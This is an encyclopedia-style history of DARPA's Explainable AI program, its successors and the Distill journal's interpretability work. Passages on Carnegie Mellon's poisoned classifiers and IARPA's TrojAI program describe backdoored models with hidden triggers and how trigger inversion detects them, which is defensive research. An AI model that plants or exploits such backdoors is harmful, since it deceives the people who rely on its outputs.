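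In 2016 DARPA proposed three levels of testing: automatic checks that developers could run at any time, perhaps monthly tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk (a website where people do small tasks for pay), and yearly experiments with people doing more complex tasks. DARPA made these levels part of a funding program. They are close to the three levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim published the following year.

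DARPA's plan for common test problems seems to have loosened over time. In the announcement, all the teams were to face common problems in Phase 2, defined by the evaluator. By 2019 Gunning and Aha described the Phase 2 problems as "selected by the system developers and the XAI evaluator". Common problems would have allowed a direct comparison of the 11 approaches. A team that tests its explanations on its own game can show that they help players of that game, but nobody can tell from the result whether another team's explanations would have helped more.

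### Oregon State: from a learned agent to an Army procedure

Oregon State's team, under Alan Fern, set out to help test pilots decide whether to accept an autonomous system. In the team's original design, a programmer writes a program with gaps, called choice points, where the right action is hard to specify. Reinforcement learning then trains a deep network to make each choice. Because nobody can read those networks, the team trained an explanation network alongside each one to reduce its decision to a small number of features. Experts would name these features, and an interface would let the user search thousands of decisions for those worth examining.

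*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, a 2021 summary by team members Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes a test of explanations on people. The team wrote a simple game in which an AI-controlled tank has to choose which of four surrounding quadrants to attack. They divided 124 people with no training in AI among four versions of the interface. One version gave no explanation, another showed saliency maps of the game screen, a third showed reward bars, which broke down the AI's forecast of its future score by type of reward, and the last showed both.

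Each session took two hours. Participants followed the AI through 14 decisions, predicting each one before they saw it and the explanation. At the end they wrote down how they thought the AI worked, and the researchers scored these accounts against a rubric.

Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better accounts than the group that saw neither. The reward bars helped people predict the AI's next move more than the saliency maps did. But in every group the success rate varied greatly from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that anyone improved with practice. Dodge and colleagues concluded that no version was clearly best. They suspected that people struggled to form a coherent idea of the AI because it had no coherent model of its own.

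They therefore built a second agent, for a game based on StarCraft II, that learns to predict what will follow from each action and searches ahead through the possibilities before it acts. The resulting search tree is a complete record of why the agent chose a move, but it is too large to take in, so the interface showed part of it at a time. In a study of 22 students, 11 saw explanations from this agent and 11 saw explanations from an agent without a model of the future, which had only one layer of options to display. The first group made 48 statements about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second made 20. This is weak evidence that the first group understood its agent better, because the study was small and a deeper tree gives people more to comment on.

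The researchers noticed that these participants had to invent a method for examining the AI as they went along. Since the 1970s, the US Army has used the after-action review, in which soldiers compare what they expected to happen with what did happen and work out why. Dodge and colleagues adapted it for AI. At regular points in the game, the user writes down what should happen next, watches what does happen, explains why, and records what to learn from it. In the final experiment, two groups of experienced players looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning using the same explanations, and one group also followed the review procedure. That group found significantly more of the flaws, and a significantly larger share of the flaws it reported were real.

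In the last experiment, the explanations stayed the same and only the way people used them changed. DARPA's three strategies all concern how to build or approximate a model, so they would not have led researchers to this improvement.

### Results across the program

By the summer of 2021 the teams had run studies with about 12,700 participants, according to Turek's slides for the National Academies, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. About 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example through Mechanical Turk. A researcher guided the other 1,900 through the experiment, in person or by video call.

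Turek listed six lessons from this work:

- users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions;
- explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for the explanation to help;
- they help more when the AI is wrong, and are especially valuable in unusual cases;
- the mental effort of reading an explanation can make performance worse;
- measurements can change over time;
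- letting users give the system advice raises their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

The first lesson describes what people like, which is little evidence of whether explanations work. The next three are more informative because they identify limits on when explanations help. Explanations take attention to read, and on an easy task the extra reading brings no benefit because the user would probably have been right anyway. When the AI is wrong, an explanation can give the user a reason to overrule it, which an answer alone does not. For an intelligence analyst who mostly sees correct recommendations, it might be best to show an explanation only when there is some sign of an error.

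The strength of the evidence for each lesson is hard to judge. Turek's slide gives no effect sizes and cites a report on the Phase 1 evaluations from May 2019, two years before the program ended, so some of the lessons may rest on the early experiments and not on all 12,700 participants.

In one project, Rutgers and GE Healthcare worked on an algorithm that looks for collapsed lungs in chest images. Their method explained each decision by showing the radiologist a few training images, chosen to teach the reason for the decision as efficiently as possible. In a user study, radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted the patient's actual condition. This is a good result on the mental-model measure, since the doctors had learned how the algorithm behaves. It doesn't show whether they made better diagnoses with the algorithm, which the task-performance measure was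 meant to test.

Carnegie Mellon's team applied explanation tools to classifiers that an attacker had poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger in an image would produce a wrong answer. As of September 2020, a person using the tool detected poisoned classifiers better than automated systems alone. The team also found that people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model, because they did not need the exact trigger. The users were security specialists inspecting a model, rather than the analyst and the drone operator in the original plan.

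Researchers at Berkeley reversed the direction of explanation by letting people give a self-driving system advice as written rules. Turek reported that this improved safety and raised users' trust. But DARPA's original goal, as worded in 2016, was appropriate trust, and a system could fail to meet it by making people trust it more than it deserved. The abstract of the 2021 retrospective omits "appropriate" and gives the less demanding goal of helping users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word may have been dropped only for brevity.

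### The retrospective and the teams' complaints

Four people close to the program's management wrote the retrospective: Gunning and Turek at DARPA, Eric Vorm at the Naval Research Laboratory, and Yunyan Wang at the consulting company Quantitative Scientific Solutions. They set out to cover both the program's failures and its successes. Turek's six lessons, from the same year, give a fair idea of how the managers saw the program. Explanations help under some conditions and hinder under others, and researchers still need to identify those conditions.

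Some of the researchers who built the systems had more basic complaints. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce and colleagues listed four conclusions from their time in the program. They agreed with the managers that an explanation has to fit its situation closely. They also wrote that causal models allow rich explanations, but that it isn't always clear how to present them to a user. The other two conclusions are harder to reconcile with the program's plan.

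One account from inside the program reported that many reinforcement-learning agents that seem to perform very well are "extremely brittle" and do not lend themselves to explanation. DARPA had assumed that a capable system has reasons for what it does and that the challenge is to extract them. But an agent that wins a game by exploiting accidental regularities may have no reasons that a person would recognize, and an accurate explanation of its moves would only list those regularities. Oregon State's researchers had reached a similar view from their own reinforcement-learning experiments, attributing their first results to an AI without a coherent model. Both accounts put part of the blame on the systems that DARPA had asked researchers to explain.

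The other conclusion was that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and that these are often hard to break. In IHMC's diagram, an explanation first revises the user's mental model, and the later steps depend on that revision, so they don't happen if users keep a wrong model despite the explanation. The tank game results are consistent with this conclusion, since no group showed any sign of learning over 14 rounds of prediction and feedback.

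These complaints are consistent with Turek's list, but they change the advice that follows from it. A developer following the managers' lessons would respond to a disappointing explanation by redesigning the interface or showing explanations less often. Druce and colleagues' experience suggests first checking whether the agent is stable enough to explain.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

DARPA built the program on the premise that more explainable models are usually less accurate. In the 2016 announcement, it wrote that "there is an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. It ranked deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method and placed decision trees near the other end. DARPA aimed to give developers a range of methods along this scale and, if possible, to improve explainability without losing accuracy.

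In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known objection, arguing that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. When the data consist of meaningful variables, such as a patient's age and medical history, simple models are frequently about as accurate as complicated ones, especially after researchers have spent time preparing the data. She criticized DARPA's illustrative graph of the trade-off because it did not refer to any data set or defined measure of interpretability. In her most quoted example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of past offenses predicted which defendants in a Florida county would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial product whose formula is secret.

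Rudin thought the belief in a trade-off was both mistaken and harmful. People who expect a readable model to perform worse do not try to build one. Instead, they use a black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. For decisions about bail or medical treatment, she wanted people to use a readable model from the start.

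DARPA knew of this work. The announcement's example of a simple, readable model was a type of rule list that Rudin had helped develop. But DARPA recommended such models "even if their performance is less than optimal", while Rudin rejected the assumption that they must perform worse.

The program's results don't settle the dispute, partly because of the problems DARPA chose. Video, photographs and game screens consist of raw pixels, and a rule about a single pixel is meaningless to a person. Deep networks had their clearest advantage on this kind of data, so the premise was most plausible there. Rudin's evidence was strongest on tables of meaningful variables, which few of the teams used. She also pointed to image classifiers that justify a decision by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, with little loss of accuracy, but she had much less evidence for images.

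The program's most direct evidence comes from Guided Zoom, a technique from the Berkeley team. It starts with an ordinary deep network's top few guesses about an image. An algorithm originally designed for explanation finds the part of the image that supports each guess, and Guided Zoom compares that part with what the network relied on for the same class in training. If the network identifies a bird's species from its wing but learned to recognize that species by its head, the technique gives that guess less weight. It works best on classes that look very similar.

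| Data set | Conventional network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

Accuracy rose by between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points, which for birds removed about 15% of the errors. Turek presented these gains as proof that explanation techniques can improve a model's performance, and they are evidence against the idea that any step toward explanation reduces accuracy. They neither support nor contradict Rudin's claim, however, because the classifier is still a deep network that nobody can interpret, and Guided Zoom only makes better use of its evidence. A test of her claim would compare the best interpretable model with the best black box on the same data, after equal effort on both.

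The evaluation plan nearly provided such a test. Its control condition required a leading system without explanations, and evaluators recorded whether each team's model was more or less accurate than that baseline. Results from 11 approaches on several problems could have replaced the notional graph with one based on data, but Turek was still showing the notional graph in 2021.

DARPA's wording became more cautious over time. In 2016 the agency wrote that there "is" an inherent tension between performance and explainability. Three years later Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be" one, and the retrospective described it as something the program had "assumed". A trade-off may well exist for particular kinds of data and methods at a given time, but neither DARPA nor its teams showed that it is inherent.

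## Explainable AI research after the DARPA program ended

DARPA's Explainable AI program ended in 2021. Some of its participants found other sponsors in the US government, and university researchers set up an annual conference on explainable AI. Other researchers pooled the results of many experiments to find out whether explanations help people make better decisions.

### The toolkit and its new sponsor

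XAITK, the program's public toolkit, combines a searchable repository of independent contributions with a more integrated set of software. Kitware, a company in New York State, led its creation. Hu, Tunison and colleagues described the toolkit in *XAITK* (2021), a journal article published the year the program ended.

Kitware has kept developing xaitk-saliency, one of the toolkit's packages, which makes saliency maps for image models. One of its methods works like Zeiler and Fergus's grey-square test. The XAITK documentation lists uses in object detection and reinforcement learning. Saliency maps explain a finished model from outside, whereas many of DARPA's teams had set out to change the models.

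The Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes AI across the US Defense Department, now funds XAITK. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract from the office to develop XAITK and a second toolkit, which tests how image models perform under realistic disturbances. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the award was for one year, and the company was exploring how to use the two together. Testers would alter an image as a particular sensor might, and if the model failed, a saliency map would help explain the failure. The intended user is therefore an engineer checking a model before the military relies on it, whereas DARPA had planned for an analyst or a drone operator who had to act on the model's output.

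The software index depscope lists 21 versions of the *xaitk-saliency* package and dates the last update to 10 February 2026, although that may be when the index refreshed its entry. It also shows 377 downloads a week, which is few for a general tool but plausible for one with a specialized military use.

### Sabotaged models

While DARPA's program was still running, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a program called TrojAI. A trojan is a hidden fault that a trigger sets off, as in the poisoned classifiers that Carnegie Mellon's team examined. According to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and work began in 2020. IARPA extended the program in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and ways of removing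 trojans.

The Carnegie Mellon team did that work with TrojAI. The team's tool altered images until the classifier changed its answer, producing a rough picture of a possible trigger. A person then cut out the suspicious pattern and tried it on other images. Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion, in which software works backward from the model to find the trigger, was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI. The Carnegie Mellon tool used a similar idea but left the final judgment to a person.

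IARPA could compare its teams more directly than DARPA could. Its evaluators knew which models contained a trojan, so they could run every team's detector on the same hidden set of models and post the scores on a public leaderboard. Explanations cannot be scored this way, because their quality depends on who reads them and for what purpose.

The TrojAI researchers also found "natural" trojans, which models learn from their training data without any attacker. For example, a model might always associate cows with grass, much as the 2019 horse classifier relied on a tag in the corner of the picture. A tool for finding sabotage can therefore also find ordinary mistakes. But detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, which have too many possible triggers to search.

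### In the Moment

In July 2021, Matt Turek, who managed the Explainable AI program at its end, gave a different problem about a third of his slides for the National Academies. These slides dealt with decisions that have no right answer, such as those in which every option does harm. In his example from medical imaging, radiologists may outline the same tumor differently, but a researcher can still measure how close a program's outline is to the range of theirs. He proposed doing the same for decisions by giving identical scenarios to trusted people and to an AI system, turning each set of answers into a profile, and scoring how well the profiles match.

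This became the In the Moment program, which DARPA announced in March 2022 with Turek as manager (DARPA, 2022). It started with battlefield triage, where medics must decide whom to treat first. According to DARPA (2023), the profiles describe attributes such as how a person responds to time pressure and which values guide the order of care.

In the Explainable AI program, users saw reasons for a recommendation and decided whether to accept it. DARPA's In the Moment program is meant for decisions that people do not approve individually. The program announcement, quoted in Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm*, calls this "human off-the-loop". In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), Turek defined the trust he wanted to study as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. He presented the alignment score as a way to establish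 appropriate trust, the goal DARPA had set for explanations in 2016. However, a high score shows only that a system decides as the reference group does, so its value depends on how well that group was chosen.

Kitware also worked on this program. In its system, a large language model rates how strongly each option reflects the chosen attributes, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the target profile. Kitware's own account, *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, reports that the system beat baseline models and earned higher trust ratings in the first phase. The second phase began in April 2025 and added cybersecurity. One target is to raise how often people prefer to delegate to the aligned system from 60% to 85%.

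| Participant | Role in DARPA's Explainable AI program | Other or later work | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitware | Led the creation of the toolkit | Toolkit development | Chief Digital and AI Office |
| Kitware | As above | Algorithms for triage and cybersecurity decisions | DARPA |
| SRI International | Led a data analytics team | Trojan detection, partly from patterns in which inputs affect the output | IARPA |
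| Carnegie Mellon University | Led an autonomy team | Its Software Engineering Institute helped evaluate TrojAI | IARPA |

SRI and Carnegie Mellon are large institutions, so the researchers on TrojAI may not have been the same people who had worked for DARPA. All these sponsors were still defense or intelligence agencies, and the work involved testing models or delegating to them. None of it continued DARPA's original project of explaining recommendations to the people who use them.

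### Whether explanations improve decisions

Experiments on AI assistance use different comparisons. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases, a program in 90%, and the doctor with the program in 80%. The program has helped the doctor, but patients would do better with the program alone. Neither comparison shows what an explanation adds, so researchers also have to test the same program with and without its explanations, as DARPA's evaluators did.

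A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 74 studies, mostly of older, non-generative AI. On average, people with AI help did worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). Giving people explanations along with the AI's help did not reverse this result.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the same studies and found that most participants were never told whether their answers were right. Participants had a median of 30 trials in a single session, without practice. When they saw explanations but got no feedback, the result was −0.31 (148 results, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, it was +0.30, but with only 24 results and an interval from −0.18 to 0.48.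 Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn when the AI's reasoning is reliable.

That is plausible, but none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that included it may differ from the rest in other ways. Feedback also doesn't always lead to learning. It had not helped the players of Oregon State's tank game, although they were predicting the AI's behavior, not judging its advice.

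In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI help did better than people without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI help did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). This is the most favorable finding for explanations in the two meta-analyses, but it is exploratory. The studies with explanations may also have used different tasks or participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that analyzing such factors separately, as they did, cannot isolate the effect of each. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

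Some medical studies directly compare AI assistance with and without explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions in one phase with the AI's predictions alone and in another with explanations added. With explanations, their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas detected and the share of harmless lesions correctly cleared) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.29, p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Since the same people took part in both phases, practice may explain part of the gain.

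Two reviews of medical studies differ in how well they isolate the effect of explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) covers 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) counts positive effects on diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies, but one of its examples is a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% when neurosurgeons received both AI predictions and explanations. The predictions alone could account for that rise. The first count is therefore better evidence about explanations, though neither count reflects how large the effects were.

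One reason for the mixed results is that people may learn nothing new from an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two controlled studies. In one, people tried to spot deceptive text, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text expressed positive or negative feelings, and explanations helped little because they added almost no information beyond what people had already worked out with the AI's prediction. Designers could first run a pilot without explanations to find out what people miss, then choose explanations that supply it. This fits the DARPA managers' finding that explanations help only when the task is hard enough.

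### The case for explanations in medicine and finance

Defenders of explainable AI reply that explanations have purposes other than raising accuracy in an experiment. According to *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, doctors in poorer countries depend more on understanding an AI result because, unlike doctors in well-equipped hospitals, they often can't check a doubtful one with another test or a specialist's opinion. With tools that assess the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, explanations listing a patient's risk factors helped clinicians interpret the result and explain it to the patient.

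A doctor with no other way to check an AI's result is the most likely to be misled by a convincing explanation of a wrong answer. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the way persuasive explanations can create unwarranted trust and do harm. But the 2026 review of 13 studies also mentions two in which clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained incorrect advice, as they should if the explanation is good. Many medical studies measure whether explanations raise trust, and by that measure these two results would be failures.

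*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews 20 studies of AI for scans done at the patient's side. Fifteen did not mention explainability, and only two showed explanations to the clinicians. None tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or changed their decisions because of them.

In finance, the person who needs the explanation may not be the one making the decision. In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) list bankers among the expert users of explanations and bank customers among the people affected. A customer refused a loan may want to know what to change or whether to contest the refusal, and some laws give people a right to reasons. Experiments on whether explanations make bankers more accurate do not test whether the explanations help customers. A fair test would measure whether customers could use them to find a mistake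 or reapply successfully.

### The response to large language models

Bello and colleagues propose using language models to deliver explanations. In their framework, an established technique such as LIME or SHAP first explains a model's prediction. Users then add their own knowledge, and a language model puts the result into plain language for people without technical training. This could make explanations easier to read, but the language model could also introduce errors. It may leave out the uncertainty in a result or, like DARPA's caption-writing networks, give a reason that played no part in the decision.

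Kitware's triage system has a similar limit. Anyone can follow how it calculates a choice from the language model's ratings. The model also writes out its reasoning for each rating, but that text does not prove how it arrived at the number.

Other researchers tried to explain the language models themselves, using methods from mechanistic interpretability. The XIR Workshop on explainable search lists among its *Accepted Papers* one on "mechanistic probes" of language models that rank search results. *The 5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (CVF, 2026) includes a paper on whether cross-layer transcoders, a tool from mechanistic interpretability, can stand in for the activations of an image model. So the labels "explainable" and "mechanistic" no longer separate the methods as clearly as they did around 2020.

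### The World Conference and the state of the field

The World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence has met every year since 2023. The third was held in Istanbul on 9–11 July 2025, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Guidotti, Schmid and Longo, 2026) collects its 96 papers in five open-access volumes. The organizers scheduled the fourth for Fortaleza, Brazil, on 1–3 July 2026. The conference is a more durable institution for the field than workshops such as WHI, which last met at ICML in 2020, because it publishes formal proceedings and does not need a larger conference to accept it each year.

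Its subjects are also broader. Ferreira's *CFP* (2025), the call for papers for the Brazilian meeting, invites researchers from psychology, philosophy, law and social science as well as computer science. ATB, an agricultural research institute in Potsdam, advertised the meeting and listed technical methods as one of seven main topics. Another series, EXPLAINS, is part of a larger conference on computational intelligence and also has separate areas for applications and for social and legal issues.

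Explainable AI research continued after DARPA's funding ended. Ninety-six papers is few beside the thousands at the largest machine learning conferences, but a conference count leaves out papers in medical and business journals, so it cannot show whether the field shrank relative to machine learning. Yearly publication counts are better evidence. The move toward applications is clearer. Much of the best evidence since 2021 on how explanations affect users comes from medicine, and the software that the Pentagon still pays for is a tool for testing image models.

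## Distill, the journal that ran from 2017 to 2021

Chris Olah and Shan Carter of the Google Brain research group launched Distill, an online machine learning journal, on 20 March 2017, seven weeks before the teams in DARPA's Explainable AI program first met. Olah and Carter wanted researchers to explain their work better. Interpretability was only one of the journal's subjects. Distill published about 30 articles before the editors stopped in 2021, including the series in which Olah and his colleagues set out the research program now called mechanistic interpretability.

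### The launch and its date

In *Distill*, a post on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) complained that no machine learning journal or conference specialized in interactive explanations, partly because a PDF cannot hold a diagram that responds to the reader. Researchers who made such explanations got little academic credit for them. Carter and Olah therefore planned a journal, prizes for outstanding work and software tools for writing interactive articles. They named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as collaborators. Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* gives the value of the prizes as $10,000.

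Michael Nielsen, a research fellow at YC Research, sat on the journal's steering committee. In *Distill*, Y Combinator's announcement of the same day, Nielsen (2017) hoped for articles that would let readers change a model and test their own hypotheses. Packt's *Momentum works* lists two other members: Mike Bostock, who created a widely used graphics library, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at the *New York Times*.

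Distill's website gives its years as 2016–2021, and four of its articles date from 2016. Kent Anderson, in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), noted that the first article was dated September 2016, six months before the launch. But the committee, the prizes and the public invitation to submit came in March 2017, so 2017 is the better starting date for the journal as an institution.

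### How the journal worked

The editors accepted new research, explanations of existing research, commentaries on subjects such as public policy, and "artifacts" such as data sets and tools. They set no word limit. In Distill's guide for authors, they warned that writing and illustrating an outstanding article often takes more than 100 hours.

Authors submitted an article as a repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. An editor took one to four weeks to decide whether it suited the journal, and peer review then took about one to three months. Reviewers judged whether the article advanced discussion among researchers, explained its subject very well, and was open about its weaknesses. Their comments were on GitHub, and anyone could read them once the article was published. Readers could raise new problems after publication, and the editors could display a serious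 one in the article's margin if the author ignored it. The earliest articles had only informal review because the journal had no written policy yet.

Unlike papers at the Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, Distill articles counted as formal publications. The editors rejected work that was substantially the same as something already formally published, because they did not want people to see Distill articles as blog posts accompanying the real paper.

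The editors were unpaid. On some early articles they spent more than 50 hours helping the authors with diagrams and writing.

### Thirty articles, about a third on interpretability

Distill's list of articles has 32 entries, two of which are editorials. The table counts the other 30 by year, with dates from indexes such as ML Anthology's *Distill 2017*. Each of the journal's two "threads", which were collections of short articles, counts as one article.

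| Year | Articles | On interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | 0 |
| 2017 | 5 | 1 |
| 2018 | 3 | 2 |
| 2019 | 8 | 2 |
| 2020 | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 10 |

The last column is based on titles and one-line descriptions, so another reader's count might differ by one or two. Counting the articles in each thread separately would raise interpretability's share above a third, because nine of them are in the Circuits thread.

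Olah was an author of seven of the ten. The other three came from outside his group. One of them, by Pascal Sturmfels with Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who had devised SHAP, examined how an explanation changes with the choice of baseline, the neutral input that some explanation methods use for comparison.

### From single neurons to a map of the network

"Feature Visualization" (2017), by Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, examined what the parts of an image classifier respond to. Its method, similar to Erhan and colleagues' from 2009, starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make a chosen neuron more active. Everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so the picture is evidence of what causes the neuron to respond. Photographs that activate the neuron are weaker evidence, since they may share something irrelevant,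 such as a background. One neuron in the article responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no obvious connection.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018), by Olah and six co-authors, combined pictures of what neurons respond to with saliency maps, because the pictures alone do not show whether a neuron mattered in a particular decision. Its interactive displays let a user see both what the network had detected in a photograph and how much each detected feature contributed to the answer.

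For "Activation Atlas" (2019), Carter, Olah and three others collected millions of activations from an image classifier. They mapped what the network could represent using feature inversion, which generates an image that would produce a given set of activations. The map covers combinations of neurons, which pictures of single neurons leave out.

These three articles describe what a network responds to, but they do not explain how a neuron responds to a cat's face. That depends on the weights connecting it to earlier neurons. Olah began studying those weights in 2018 and later started an interpretability team at OpenAI.

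### The Circuits thread

On 10 March 2020, Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues at OpenAI published "Zoom In", the first of nine articles in Distill's Circuits thread, which ran until April 2021. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, because a group of people could realistically examine it neuron by neuron.

The thread was also an experiment in publishing. Distill invited short, exploratory articles and critical comments from experts in neighboring fields, and participants organized the work in an open Slack channel. Previous authors decided which articles to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. In 2020 the channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active. But the thread drew few outside authors. It lists only nine contributors, six of whom wrote "Zoom In".

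Olah and colleagues made three claims in "Zoom In", which they called speculative:

- Features are the basic units of a neural network, and each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer. Often a single neuron is enough.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can study these rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

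Olah and colleagues modeled the list on three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim, about how cells form, was badly wrong, but they thought a strong claim was worth stating clearly even if it might be false.

Olah and colleagues had their best evidence for individual features. Other researchers doubted that networks detect anything as meaningful as an ear or a wheel, and some believed that image classifiers mostly recognize textures. Olah's group chose neurons that seemed to detect curves and tested them in seven ways. In one test, they rotated a photograph that activated one of these neurons. That neuron's response gradually faded, and the neuron for the next angle began to respond.

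The researchers called their evidence for the third claim "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors in several networks of different designs but had not shown that whole circuits recur.

### How the curve circuit works

In one early layer of InceptionV1, a family of neurons responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at a different angle. The activation $y$ of such a neuron is

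$$y=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i\sum_p w_{i,p}\,x_{i,p}+b\Big)$$

where $x_{i,p}$ is the activation of earlier neuron $i$ at position $p$, $w_{i,p}$ is the weight on it, and $b$ is a constant. The positions form a 5×5 grid, so each earlier neuron has 25 weights, which a researcher can draw as a small picture.

Some of the earlier neurons are simpler curve detectors. When a simpler detector has the same orientation as the later neuron, its positive weights form an arc, surrounded by zero or slightly negative weights. The later neuron therefore becomes active when short pieces of curve line up along that arc. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so a curve that bends the other way suppresses the neuron. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the later neuron's orientation.

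If this account is right, a person should be able to build a curve detector by setting the weights by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*, and their hand-made network reproduced the main ideas of the learned algorithm. The account is still incomplete, because the neurons also have many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand, and the 5×5 pictures merge two steps of the network and ignore a nonlinear operation between them.

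Circuits deeper in the network were harder to interpret. One neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. The network can still tell cars from dogs as long as they do not appear together. But if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them combines 25 possible connections that a researcher has to separate.

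DARPA had judged explanations largely by whether they helped users, and other researchers wanted standard benchmarks. Olah and colleagues argued for a third approach, borrowed from the natural sciences, in which a researcher makes a claim about a network and tries to prove it false. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. This standard is strict, but a correct claim about one circuit covers only a tiny part of what the network does, and meeting the standard doesn't show whether the knowledge would help anyone use the network.

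### Why Olah chose "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first public use of the term "mechanistic interpretability" to the Circuits thread. They quote a phrase about "mechanistic implementations of neurons" from the closing note on contributions in "Zoom In". Wiegreffe (2024) puts the move to Anthropic's successor series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, in December 2021. The first explicit definition of the term appeared there, after nearly two years of use.

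In 2024 Olah explained his choice of term in social media posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote. Around 2018, many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply skeptical of saliency maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a term that would persuade such people to take a second look at his work. At OpenAI he used it for his team's goal of understanding how a network's weights correspond to algorithms.

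Skeptics had good reasons, such as the results of Hooker and colleagues' 2018 retraining test. Olah gave his explanation from memory years later, but it fits what he and his co-authors wrote in 2020, when they mentioned that interpretability researchers worried about not being taken seriously. The separation from saliency maps did not last, because mechanistic interpretability researchers have since adopted methods that use gradients to estimate how much each part of a model contributes to an output, as many saliency maps do for pixels.

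### Complaints about Google's influence

Anderson, a former publishing executive, wrote his criticism in The Scholarly Kitchen in June 2018, 15 months after the launch. Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organization, but he found no record of it as a separate legal entity, and Google owned its web address. By his count, 21 of the journal's 26 authors worked at Google and 12 were editors. Those 12 were only three people, because he counted Olah six times, Carter five times and Arvind Satyanarayan once. Even without the repeats, he had a point about the editors' role, since Olah or Carter was an author of 13 of the 30 articles Distill eventually published.

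Anderson also reported that the organizers had planned to award the first prize from a $125,000 fund by January 2018 but had announced no winner. He had seen only one article that year and concluded that the journal was losing momentum. His conclusion was premature, as Distill published eight articles in 2019, its most productive year. The blogger Stephen Downes replied that people already took Distill seriously and that traditional journals were the ones that needed to change.

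The editors later adopted a rule that nobody could handle the review of their own article. When there was a conflict of interest, they were to appoint an outside researcher as acting editor.

### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021, the editors announced a one-year break, which became indefinite. In their notice, Distill (2021), they wrote that they no longer believed in the reasoning behind the journal. They had expected journal publication to win academic credit for unusual work, but open-minded institutions valued good work wherever it appeared, and conservative ones were not persuaded by journal publication. The editors had also thought that authors lacked a place to publish, but they now believed the greater obstacle was the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills that the work required.

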